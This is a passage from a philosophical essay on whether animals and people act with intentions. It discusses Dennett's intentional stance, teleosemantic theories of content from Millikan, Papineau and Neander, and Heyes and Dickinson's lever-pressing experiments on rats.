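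The second reply seems right, but it doesn't show that selection itself has intentionality. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) agrees with Dennett that physics alone does not reveal the patterns in natural selection, but he argues that "Mother Nature's beliefs" add nothing to the explanation, because she does whatever she "desires". Millikan argues similarly in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that nothing in selection resembles an inference, and that we could find beliefs there only by saying of every product that nature wanted it and believed this was the way to make it.

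Dennett denied that a lectern has beliefs because attributing them to it adds nothing to our predictions, and attributing beliefs to Mother Nature seems to fail the same test. He could settle for the weaker claim that the meaning of our thoughts depends on a history of selection that has no meaning itself. Our thoughts would then not have borrowed their meaning from something that already had it, but we still couldn't find out what they mean just by looking inward.

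Bennett doubted even the weaker claim. Dennett had said that we can't attribute beliefs without assumptions about what selection favoured, but people attributed beliefs for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. Dennett's reason was that without such assumptions we couldn't say that an animal is mistaken. Bennett imagined an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes, when the wind blows one past, a fly-sized piece of bark. We might say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it only ever wanted something small and dark. He suggested that we could decide by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in other ways too, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies and was mistaken. He did think that evolution, like learning, can explain why an animal that has run and climbed for food will probably also dig for it, and so why we can trust predictions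 based on its desires.

Bence Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, criticised the comparison between selection and a designer. He argued that a computer's intentionality is derived because its programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Dennett therefore needs selection to be enough to explain what our minds are supposed to do, and Nanay gave two reasons to doubt that it is.

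The first comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that selection only eliminates. Suppose that an animal has a useful trait because its mother had a mutation and passed it on. The mother's brother lacked the trait and died young, but his death made no difference to what the animal inherited, so selection doesn't explain why it has the trait. Neander answered that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects build up over generations. Nanay did not try to settle this dispute, and he allowed that even if selection can't explain why you or I have minds with certain capacities, it might explain why the human population has them, which would be enough for Dennett. But he thought Dennett can't take a disputed claim for granted.

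Nanay's second reason concerns what makes two organs the same kind. This corkscrew is for opening bottles because it is a corkscrew and somebody designed corkscrews to do that. Similarly, my heart is for pumping if selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping and mine is the same kind of organ as theirs. This explanation needs an account of what makes my heart and theirs the same kind.

- If it is the function of pumping, the explanation is circular, since the function is what we set out to explain.
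- Shape won't do, because fish hearts have one auricle and amphibian hearts have two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Descent from the same genes would put an eagle's wing in the same category as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.
- If we count only recent ancestors, we separate the wing from the foreleg, but we also separate the eagle's eye from the amphibian's. To keep the eyes together, Nanay argued, we have to ask what selection favoured each organ for, which brings back function.

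This would be a problem for any historical account of function, including Neander's, but there may be a way round it. We can ask what recent selection favoured in the line of organs this one descends from, without first deciding what to call them. The answer is flying for the eagle's forelimb and seeing for its eye, and we don't need to know whether the amphibian's eye belongs to the same category. Nanay claimed only that Dennett's way of putting computers on a level with us fails, not that computers can't think.

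Millikan shares Dennett's belief that selection matters to the mind, but she thinks he has the stances in the wrong order. If you see a corner of a sheet of paper with ink marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you should expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you think someone drew a map. Likewise, she argues, an animal's sensible behaviour so far gives us no reason to expect more of it unless something has shaped the animal to behave sensibly. So the intentional stance works only because the design stance does, and what selection designed an animal to do is a matter of historical fact rather than interpretation. The facts can be clear even though the evidence for them may be poor.

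She accepts that some functions are indeterminate. The size and shape of a peacock's tail, for example, are a compromise between flying and attracting mates. But she thinks this indeterminacy is local, and doesn't spread to everything else as it would if each state got its meaning only from its connections with all the others. Her own theory, on which inner states get their meaning from their functions, is the best-known rival to Dennett's among theories that start from evolution.

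Dennett answered the appeal to history by arguing that if someone tries to make a pocket watch but produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, knowing exactly what the maker wanted doesn't settle what the object is. This is less convincing for organs than for paperweights. Dennett himself used the franchise-holder's choice to decide whether the machine in Panama was right, and that choice is a fact about the past. He added that the choice itself needs interpreting, since the franchise-holder may be a fool. But a foolish choice is still a choice of one thing rather than another, and Millikan could say the same of selection.

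Millikan also warns against treating every predictable effect of someone's behaviour as intended. She describes a man called William who belittles the accomplishments of anyone he wants to impress, and so insults them. The insult is predictable, but he doesn't intend it, any more than people who blink are trying to point their eyelashes at their toes. Dennett could probably agree, because the desire to impress explains more of what William does than a desire to insult would. The angry man is a harder case, because wanting to get his way might fit everything he does about as well as fury alone. If so, Dennett would think there was nothing more to find out, whereas Millikan would still ask what selection, or his own learning, had shaped his outbursts to do.

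## The view that selection gives inner states their meaning

Millikan takes the teleosemantic side of this dispute. On teleosemantic theories, the functions that give an inner state its meaning may belong to the state itself or to the parts of the animal that make and use it. If such a theory is right, there can be a fact about whether some state in the angry man is directed at making his brother give in.

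### How a state can be wrong

The simplest way to connect an inner state with the world is through its causes. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, a state means that a cat is present if a cat's presence always causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Her belief seems false, but because a fox caused it, the theory implies that it meant something like "cat or small fox" and was therefore true. Every other apparent mistake would widen the meaning in the same way, so nobody could ever be wrong.

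A state might mean whatever causes it in ideal conditions, such as good light and a close view, but it is hard to specify those conditions without describing them as the ones in which people get things right.

Teleosemantic theories use function to explain what signals and inner states mean. A signal or inner state that has a function can fail at it, as a damaged heart does. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau supposes, without claiming it is true, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. In his view the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up has helped monkeys only when there was an eagle. Selection could favour monkeys that give the alarm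 too readily, because missing an eagle can be fatal, while looking up at a cloud only wastes a moment. A signal can therefore be false most of the time and still have its function, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

### Producers, consumers and mappings

In Millikan's detailed version of this view, every representation passes from a *producer*, which makes it, to a *consumer*, which responds to it. These can be two animals or two parts of one animal, such as the visual system and the system that controls the muscles. Selection or learning must have adapted them to work together. Mann and Pain (2021) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this condition is needed because having a function is not enough for meaning. For example, the heart has the function of pumping blood, but the blood doesn't mean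 anything.

To find out what a representation means on this theory, we work backwards from the consumer:

1. We ask what the consumer's responses did in the past that explains why there are still consumers that respond in this way.
2. We look at the occasions when the responses had that effect, and ask what match between signals and the world helps to explain the success.
3. We state this match as a rule that pairs each signal in the system with a state of the world. A signal means whatever state the rule pairs with it, and it is false if that state does not obtain.

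When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger and otherwise only wasted energy. A splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time. If a beaver slaps its tail when there is no danger, the signal is false, even if the beaver had good reason for alarm.

The honey bee's dance needs a more complicated rule. A bee that has found nectar dances for the others, and part of the dance is a "waggle run" whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The watching bees fly accordingly. Such flights fed earlier colonies when there was nectar at the place that matched the dance, so a dance means that there is nectar in a certain direction at a certain distance. Some dances may be the first of their kind, but they still have a function, because selection favoured the whole system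 for matching dances to places. Papineau borrows Millikan's comparison with a chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching the branch it is sitting on, even if the skin has never turned that shade of brown before.

Flights to nectar have also depended on oxygen and gravity, so one might ask why the dance does not mean that there is enough oxygen. Several interpreters answer on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to the signal count, and there is plenty of oxygen whether or not a bee is dancing.

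The philosophers Hutto and Myin doubt that any of this amounts to the kind of meaning that beliefs have. They accept that selection can give an animal states that track things, and that the tracking can fail, as a car's headlight sensor can. But they deny that such states are true or false. Mann and Pain reply that this objection applies only to theories that start with natural correlations and then add a function. Millikan starts with what the consumer of a signal is supposed to do, and derives from that how the signal is supposed to match the world. If it doesn't match, it is false. This reply seems fair, at least if we are willing to call a beaver's splash false.

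### Desires, orders and intentions

Joan's belief describes how things are, whereas intending to do something is more like giving an order. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with an example from Anscombe. The same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping, but in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls a representation *directive* if its function is to guide whatever uses it to bring about the result it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. She thinks desires are directive, and can have this function even if people seldom get what they want.

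Papineau begins with desires and explains beliefs in terms of them. On his theory, a desire is for the result that selection favoured it for producing, whether that selection happened among our ancestors or in one person's learning. A belief's truth condition is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If I want food and a belief makes me go to the fridge, it is the belief that there is food in the fridge.

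A desire for food has a series of useful effects. We eat, nutrients reach the blood, and we are more likely to survive and have children. Papineau therefore has to explain why the desire is for food and not for children. He answers that each part of an organism has a *specific function*, the most immediate result it is supposed to produce. If the lungs fail, the blood doesn't carry oxygen, but the heart has still done its job by pumping. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if the stomach isn't working and the water does no good.

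The argument that organisms are adaptation-executers did not settle what an angry man might be aiming at, if not reproductive success. On Papineau's theory, the answer depends on the specific function of the motivational state behind his behaviour. Papineau thinks that some motivations are for social esteem, so there could also be one for making other people back down. But the function of the man's anger might be only to hurt whoever offended him, with their backing down as a further benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports disagreement about whether specific functions always determine what a desire is for, and anger seems likely to be one of the harder cases.

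Some desires have no history of producing their results. The Encyclopedia's examples include John's desire to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, the desire to commit suicide, and the desire for sunny weather, which can't make the sun shine. Papineau could reply that once simple desires and beliefs have content, so do the concepts in them, and we can combine these concepts in new ways. Millikan similarly argues that a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards gets its function from the system that forms desires, just as a new dance gets its function from the system of dances. Neither answer is complete, but the gaps matter less for anger, since wanting a rival to back down is not a new desire.

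Having separate beliefs and desires takes a fairly sophisticated mind. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. On Millikan's theory the call is descriptive, because coming has benefited chicks only when there was food, and it is also directive, because its function is to bring them to the food. Presumably the call brings the chicks directly, without their first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat, and drawing a conclusion. Millikan named such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She expected them to have evolved before separate beliefs and desires.

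She suggested that human intentions are also of this two-way kind. Suppose a person's brain contains a representation of what they will do this afternoon, which will guide them when the time comes. They also have to take the afternoon into account when deciding what else to do. Making a second representation for this purpose would be wasteful, so the first may serve as both an order and a forecast. Unlike the hen's call, which directs the chicks to come and describes food as being there, an intention directs and forecasts the same thing.

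This suggestion fits Bratman's view that intentions are typically parts of plans. It would also explain why people apparently can't sincerely intend to do something they believe they won't do. On Millikan's hypothesis, this is a fact about how brains work rather than about the word "intend". It would follow that wanting something is not enough for intending it. The angry man might have a desire directed at his brother's giving in, but he would not intend it unless he was also, in some way, counting on it.

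In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if a teleosemantic theory treats simple representations as both describing the world and directing action, it must treat all representations that way. If so, having both roles would not distinguish an intention from a belief. Millikan could still say that an intention is special because it predicts the same action it directs.

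### What a state is supposed to respond to

The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called the kimu, who live in a valley where predators called snorf hunt at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that they enjoy and that red things cause. To get into this state, they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "no snorf this way", since that is what had to be true for climbing to help. Pietroski found this hard to believe. Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

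Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wanted. She held that a sensory state represents what the system is supposed to respond to when it produces that state. Selection can favour a system only for responses it can make. The kimu's eyes respond to red and not to the absence of snorf, so the state means "red". It is mistaken if something that isn't red causes it, as might happen in a colour illusion. Neander also had to explain why seeing a chair is not just seeing the light from it, since the eyes respond to both. She answered that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the chair, and not the other way round.

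Papineau thinks the kimu are less of a problem for his theory than they seem. If their eyesight also helped them find apples and avoid blood, these activities would all succeed only if the state matched redness, so the state would mean "red" on his theory too. If the state never does anything except get them out of the valley, it is not so odd to say it is about safety. This is a good reply, because we naturally imagine the kimu as having eyes much like ours.

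The story resembles the case of anger, where an insult provokes the outburst and the benefit may come from something else, such as a rival's backing down. A theory based on causes will connect the man's anger with the insult, and one based on benefits will connect it with the rival. The two need not conflict, because his anger could both describe the insult and direct him towards making his rival back down. But Neander's theory is about sensory perception, and we can't easily extend it to aims. Critics have pointed out that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. Likewise, the result someone is aiming at can't have caused the aim, because it hasn't happened yet. Withrington combines the two approaches for animal signals, proposing that what a signal represents must help to explain the benefit of responding to it and must also be among the causes that make the sender signal.

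### Functions from learning

If all functions came from genetic selection, teleosemantics would cover very little of human life. For example, no genes spread because they made people want a new iPhone. Papineau answers that learning is also a kind of selection. A person tries out various responses, and those that bring rewards persist while others disappear. The responses that remain have the function of producing whatever made them persist. Dretske thought that only states shaped by such learning had the kind of content that explains behaviour.

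Millikan (2021), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, gives an example in which you smile whenever I blink, and your smiles condition me to blink more often. My blinking then has the purpose of making you smile. But I don't blink because I think of your smile, even unconsciously, and Millikan says that conditioning does not by itself produce thoughts.

Biologists usually speak of selection when some things leave more copies than others. Justin Garson argues that selection also occurs when some things last longer than others because of what they do, even if they never make copies. Selection among the connections in a growing brain would then count, and could give those connections functions. The idea needs some limit, since hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach and we don't think their hardness has a function.

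Habits can also pass from parents to children without genes. If sons who copied their father's outbursts did better than sons who didn't, outbursts could acquire a function through imitation alone.

Learning changes the case of the man whose rages keep his household quiet. If the quiet has encouraged him to go on raging, then on this broader view keeping the household quiet is a function of his rages, whatever happened among his ancestors. He may not think of the quiet when he rages, just as Millikan doesn't think of smiles when she blinks.

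### From a directed state to an intention

Millikan describes a mouse called Amos running across her kitchen floor. He is running away from the cat. He is also running towards a broom, towards London, and at thirteen times the speed of the clock's second hand. She argues that only the first description matters to someone studying behaviour, because getting away from predators helps to explain why mice run as they do. Selection can single out "running from the cat" whatever is in Amos's mind, whereas Anscombe's test for intentional action depends on what the agent knows.

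Millikan therefore separates biological purposes, such as that of a blink, from intentional ones. An animal has an intentional purpose if it achieves a biological purpose by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. The bees' dance is a representation, but it is outside the bees. If a single animal made a map of this sort inside itself and steered by it, it would have primitive thoughts, some of them about goals, though the thoughts wouldn't have to be conscious.

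Human intentions need more than pushmi-pullyu representations. People store facts they have no use for and want things they have no idea how to get. To form an intention, they have to combine beliefs with desires, which an animal that has only pushmi-pullyu representations can't do. Such an animal can't even tell whether it has reached its goal, according to a passage from Millikan's 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning* that Trakakis quotes in a work of the same title. Papineau likewise reserves desires for animals with an integrated decision-making system, which he thinks frogs lack. Neander would need a separate theory of wanting before she could say anything about intentions.

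The angry man may have a state whose function is to make his brother give in. But if rage sets off the shouting directly, as the hen's call brings the chicks, he is not acting on a belief that shouting will work. By Davidson's standard, he is not shouting in order to get his way.

It can be hard to tell whether a state represents a result or merely triggers a movement. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that a directive state represents a result if it can bring that result about through different behaviours. A nerve cell in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract in only one way, so there is no point in saying that it represents an order to contract. But a state in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement, can produce grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions. At a higher level, someone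 who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour, or look in the garden.

Ward's test concerns what a state can do now, not how it evolved. Ward also suggests a version for teleosemantics, which adds that the state must have the function of bringing about the result. Like Bennett's rule for beliefs and desires, the test depends on what we count as different behaviour. For example, someone could say that a heart has two ways of pumping blood, at 80 beats a minute and at 90. Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation might settle such cases, or that we might count only differences that matter to the system receiving the signal, but admits that both answers have problems.

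We can still apply the test to the cat. If the state that makes it arch its back would also make it hiss or strike when the dog stayed, we would have some reason to think the state represents the dog's going away. If the state can produce only an arched back, it is more like the nerve cell. But something can pass the test without being an intention. Ward thinks a bee's dance passes, because bees adjust their flight to the wind and still reach the same place, and a dance is not an intention.

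One creature can also have several purposes that conflict. Millikan's example is someone who tries not to blink. The reflex has the purpose of covering the eye, and the person has the purpose of keeping it open. Trakakis reports that Millikan counts both as real purposes because purposes of both kinds come from some form of selection. Millikan finds a similar conflict in lying. People go on using statements to inform each other because hearers get true beliefs from them often enough, but the liar uses a statement to produce a false belief.

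A single belief can have two functions as well. Papineau considers the idea that most people overrate their social standing, which is useful because it keeps them enterprising. Such a belief would do some good by being false, but it would still have the function of guiding action, and for that it must be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, believing that he is popular, won't get the money if he is wrong.

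In the same way, the man's outburst may have the purpose of making his brother give in, although the man intends to keep the peace. If a friend says the shouting was for getting his way and the man says he intended to keep the peace, both could be right.

Smith, in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, objects to Millikan's treating all these purposes alike. Smith accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them may both have proper functions, but denies that this is all that makes an intention purposeful, because an agent's intention is purposeful in the proximate sense and the mechanism in the ultimate sense, and we can't reduce the first to the second. This seems right, at least as a warning about evidence. If Smith is right, the history of anger can't by itself show that the man intended to get his way. On Millikan's theory, that history could show that something in him has that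 purpose, but we would still have to find out whether he represents the result and acts on that representation.

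## The view that the animal must represent the goal itself

To find out whether an animal represents a result and acts on that representation, we need a way to identify its beliefs and desires without asking it. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed one in 1990 and defended it against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argued that we should explain an animal's behaviour by its intentions only if experiments show that a belief and a desire rationally combine to produce it. The belief must be that the act causes some outcome, for example that pressing a lever brings food, and the desire must be for that outcome. This is close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but Heyes and Dickinson wanted a test they could use on rats.

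### Testing for the belief and the desire

We can't tell which beliefs and desires an animal has just by watching it. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A cat that walks past a full bowl may not be hungry, or it may not know the bowl has food in it. Heyes and Dickinson add that evolution has fitted most behaviour to the places where animals usually live, so even behaviour without intention will usually look sensible there. To tell whether behaviour is intentional, we have to put the animal somewhere unusual.

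We can test for the belief by changing what the act causes. If an animal approaches food because it believes that approaching gets it the food, it should stop once approaching has the opposite effect. Wayne Hershberger arranged this for chicks in 1986. When a chick walked towards its food bowl, the bowl moved away at twice the chick's speed, and when the chick walked away, the bowl followed at twice its speed, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks went on chasing the bowl. Their approach seems to be a response to the sight of food rather than something they do because they believe it will get them the food.

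Rats do better with levers. Lynn Hammond found in 1980 that thirsty rats that had been pressing a lever for water pressed much less once water came just as often without a press, so their pressing depended on whether it made water more likely.

Researchers test for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome. In 1981 Dickinson and Christopher Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused to eat that kind. When they returned the lever, pressing it delivered no food. Rats that now refused the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that refused the free ones.

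Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing the lever brought a nasty pellet, because no pellets came. They must have remembered which food the lever used to bring, and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered a press out of habit, because presses had brought rewards in the past, they would have kept pressing as before.

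Butterfill, in *Lecture 16*, lists the usual stages of the experiment: a rat learns to press a lever for sugar water, the experimenters make it ill in a different chamber and give it the sugar water again there, and then it goes back to a lever that delivers nothing. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that the illness didn't reduce the rats' pressing unless they had the sugar water again before going back to the lever. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes what a rat that hasn't had the sugar water again does if the lever still works. It presses as vigorously as a rat that likes sugar water, avoids the sugar water when it arrives, and only then stops pressing.

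Something similar can happen to people. Someone who was sick after eating oysters might order them again and discover only when the plate arrives that oysters now disgust them. In Balleine and Dickinson's view, feeling ill changes how an animal reacts to a food, but the animal has to learn from experience that the food is no longer worth working for, and until then it wants a food that it would refuse if given it.

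The same is true of hunger and thirst. Rats that have learned to press for sugar water while hungry ought to want it when they are thirsty too. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changes what they do only if they have already tried the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might make the rats thirsty, see no change in their pressing, and wrongly conclude that the pressing was not intentional. This makes failures in the desire test harder to interpret than successes.

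Long training can also make a rat fail the test. Adams reported in 1982 that rats which had earned about 100 rewards pressed less after the food was spoiled for them, but rats which had earned about 500 went on pressing as if nothing had changed. The movement is the same in both cases, but it seems to begin as something the rat does to get food and later become a habit. So whether a rat presses a lever intentionally depends on the rat and how long it has been doing it. Outbursts of temper might change in the same way, so that a man who once shouted to win now shouts out of habit.

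### What a rat that passes has shown

Some people would accept all these results and still doubt that rats have beliefs, partly because associations between ideas might be enough to explain the behaviour. According to de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, associative theories can capture what we ordinarily call deciding on the basis of beliefs and desires. In some of these theories, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that got it before. In others, the thought of a possible action calls to mind its outcome. On the second kind of theory, a rat that no longer wants sugar water doesn't press because the thought of pressing makes it think of sugar water.

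This doesn't seem to be a rival to the belief-desire explanation. If the rat's mind links pressing to sugar water, and the rat acts on the link only when it wants sugar water, the link does the job of a belief that pressing brings sugar water. The experiments exclude a cruder theory, on which the rat merely connects the lever with the press and the outcome plays no part. It is less clear whether the link also represents pressing as the *cause* of the sugar water. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that researchers who treat a lever press as evidence of causal knowledge assume what they should be investigating.

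Butterfill doubts that the rat's success makes it much like us. On his account, the rat presses the lever because it wants sugar water and pressing is in fact a good way to get it. The rat is sensitive to this fact but isn't aware of it as a reason, and it cannot care whether its actions are reasonable. He therefore distinguishes purposive actions that an agent performs merely because they suit its purpose from those it performs partly because it sees why they suit it.

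In *Lecture 16*, he also uses the rat to argue that some actions involve no intention. He counts the rat's going to the food dispenser to drink as an action, but thinks that hunger or disgust and the presence of the sugar water drive it directly, without the learned preferences that govern lever-pressing. If so, the same rat presses the lever intentionally but goes to the dispenser without any intention. Someone who thinks that all actions involve intentions could reply that going to the dispenser isn't an action in the relevant sense, and the experiments can't settle whether it is.

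### Whether the tests are fair to animals

One of Allen and Bekoff's general objections to Heyes and Dickinson's proposal, in 1995, was that nobody can test a single belief on its own. If an animal carries on when it ought to stop, we can always say it had some other belief we didn't know about. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never thought a single experiment could be decisive, and they gave the thirsty rats as an example of how easily one could mislead. But they thought we also need to be able to give up an explanation. People readily see purposes in sunflowers that turn to the light and in mimosa leaves that respond to touch, so anybody who thinks some creatures really have intentions should be able to describe the conditions in which we ought to say a creature has none.

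Allen and Bekoff's other general objection was that the tests neglect animals' evolutionary history and the places where they live. In *Cognitive Ethology and the Explanation of Nonhuman Animal Behavior*, Bekoff (1995) argues that because animals' abilities evolved in response to particular pressures, we should study them in conditions as close as possible to those in which selection took place. He quotes Heyes's earlier suggestion that an ethologist who wants to understand animal minds might hang up his field glasses and become a cognitive psychologist, and he complains that critics like her rarely consider what evidence from the field could show.

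Animals fit their usual surroundings. Bekoff concludes from this that we should study them there, where their abilities work. Heyes and Dickinson conclude from the same fact that we can learn least about intentions there, because everything works, including reflexes. I think Heyes and Dickinson are right about the particular question they asked, but their argument doesn't require a laboratory. Experimenters in the field can also change what an act leads to or present a fake threat, as some studies of alarm calls and feigned injury do.

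Allen and Bekoff also argued that Hershberger's chicks may have believed after all that approaching the bowl brings food. They noted that the chicks' approaches still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain such a belief. People go on playing slot machines that pay out less often than that.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so pecked at the signal, as pigeons do. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer came with food. Once the pigeon had stopped pecking, the signal came with food again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often go on indefinitely. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking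 brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it started the bird pecking again.

This answer is convincing for pigeons but less conclusive for chicks, because the 30 per cent figure comes from chicks and the cycle from pigeons. Also, showing that a chick's approach to food does not depend on a belief does not show that the chick has no beliefs. Walking towards food brought a chick's ancestors closer to it in nearly every situation they met, so the chick had little need to learn this for itself. It might still use beliefs to decide which way to go round an obstacle.

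Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an animal could fail the tests and still have states that are about things, such as the "search image" that helps a predator to spot its prey, or a bee's mental map. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that a state with content could cause behaviour unrelated to that content, but asked how we could tell this apart from behaviour whose cause had no content. They thought the only way to show that the map is about the landscape *for the bee*, and not just for the scientist studying it, was to find behaviour that is rational given what the map represents. Showing that the behaviour is adaptive doesn't help, because the rationality has to be the individual animal's.

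This is a reasonable requirement for intentions, but perhaps too strong for everything that has content. On Millikan's or Neander's theory, a state can be about something because of its history, whether or not the animal reasons with it.

### Dretske's requirement that the behaviour be learned

Heyes and Dickinson ask how an animal's behaviour responds to changes now, and they don't require the behaviour to have any particular origin. Dretske, by contrast, argued that an animal acts for reasons of its own only if its individual learning explains why its inner states cause the behaviour.

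One of his examples is a moth whose ears pick up the cries of a hunting bat, sending nerve signals that set off an evasive manoeuvre. The state in the moth's nervous system indicates that a bat is near. It is connected to the wings in this way because the moth's genes built it like that, and those genes are common because similar states indicated bats to its ancestors. What the state indicates to this moth plays no part in the explanation, since the moth would have the same wiring if it had grown up where there were no bats.

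Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. Afterwards it avoids monarchs and also viceroys, which look similar. The bird's own experience explains why it turns away at the sight of the butterfly. Dretske would say that the bird avoids the viceroy because of what it thinks about the viceroy, and that what it thinks may be wrong.

The obvious objection is that this excludes every innate reason. Suppose one monkey is born afraid of snakes and another has learned to be. Each sees a snake on a branch, takes a longer route to the fruit, and returns to the shorter one when the snake has gone. It would be strange to say that only the second monkey avoided the snake for a reason of its own, when the same things are going on in both. Dretske could reply that even the first monkey has learned its way around the tree, so its choice of route is partly its own. His view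 would then exclude only behaviour that is entirely innate, like the moth's. But then flexibility seems to be what matters, and learning matters because it is the usual source of flexibility.

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, sets a related condition that avoids this problem. O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly to some nectar despite plenty of evidence that something is in the way. To be an intentional agent, the bee would have to be able to get round obstacles and revise its information, and its desires, or something like them, would have to lose their force when there was no prospect of satisfying them. It would also need some independence from its biological desires, including an ability to suppress them that wasn't determined by its immediate surroundings. An innate desire can therefore move an intentional agent, as long as the agent has some control over it.

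O'Brien thinks a cat can plausibly meet these conditions. It stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog coming, and retreats to lie in the sun and watch. A child who reaches for an apple but leaves it because it belongs to a friend thinks that taking it would be wrong, whereas the cat need not judge that anything would be a mistake. O'Brien suggests treating the child's abilities as marking out one kind of intentional agent, so that the cat can still be another. I am not sure the example shows the independence O'Brien requires, because the sight of the dog could explain why the cat gave up. A cat that sometimes held back with no dog in sight would be better evidence.

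### Agents that may have no intentions

Several philosophers think that much simpler animals act, even if they represent no goals. Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across a table with a spider whose legs a boy is moving by pulling strings. Only the first spider is moving its legs. We make the same distinction between a person who raises an arm and a person whose arm somebody else lifts. Frankfurt concluded that the difference between acting and having something happen to you can't depend on abilities that only people have, such as having concepts or reflecting on their reasons.

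On his account, an agent acts when it guides its movement as the movement is happening, so that it would make corrections if something went wrong, even if none are needed. The driver of a car coasting downhill may do nothing and still be in control, because he is ready to step in. The guidance also has to come from the agent, not just from some mechanism inside it. Our pupils adjust to the light efficiently, but a mechanism guides them, so the adjustment isn't something we do.

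In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, the American philosopher Tyler Burge (2009) extends agency to still simpler organisms. He counts as primitive agency any functional behaviour that the whole organism carries out and coordinates by its own central capacities. A single-celled paramecium that swims by beating its hairs may qualify, although it doesn't perceive in his sense or represent anything. Digestion doesn't qualify, because only part of the organism carries it out, and neither does drifting with the current.

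Both accounts identify something real, but they don't compete directly with Heyes and Dickinson's. Frankfurt distinguished a movement that an agent guides from an action that the agent intends to perform, which he took to be more or less deliberate or self-conscious. By that standard, his spider acts without intending to. Frankfurt and Burge give us good grounds for saying that the cat is *doing* something when it arches its back, but to tell whether it is trying to frighten the dog, we still need to know what guides its behaviour.

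*Directed action and animal communication*, a paper from 1993, offers something in between. It defines what it is for an action to be directed at an object without mentioning intentions or reasons in the agent:

- The agent singles the object out, either by turning to it or by performing the action only when it is there.
- The agent recognises it as a suitable object.
- The goal of the action is that the object should stand in some relation to the agent or to something else.

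The cat's display probably fits this definition. The cat faces the dog, it doesn't display at furniture, and the goal is that the dog should be further away. But on this definition the goal belongs to the action, and we needn't suppose that the cat has it in mind. The definition is useful for describing what an observer can see, but it doesn't explain where the goal comes from. If the goal comes from selection, the third condition is a claim about adaptive function.

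Steward (2009) argues in *Animal Agency* that our ordinary idea of an agent doesn't depend on the idea of belief, and supports this with research on infants. In one study, György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-old babies an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. After the obstacle was removed, the babies looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, apparently surprised that it hadn't taken an efficient path to its goal. Yet most psychologists think that children this young can't attribute beliefs.

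Steward concludes that we can regard many animals as agents, while conceding that they may not have anything we could properly call beliefs. The babies' expectations undermine the assumption that we must settle whether animals have beliefs before we can ask whether they act. We can't use those expectations to determine which things really have goals, though, since circles on a screen have none.

### Davidson's argument that thought needs language

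The concession about beliefs accommodates Davidson, who thought that creatures without language cannot have beliefs and therefore cannot act intentionally in his sense. If he was right, even rats that pass Dickinson's tests have not shown that they have intentions.

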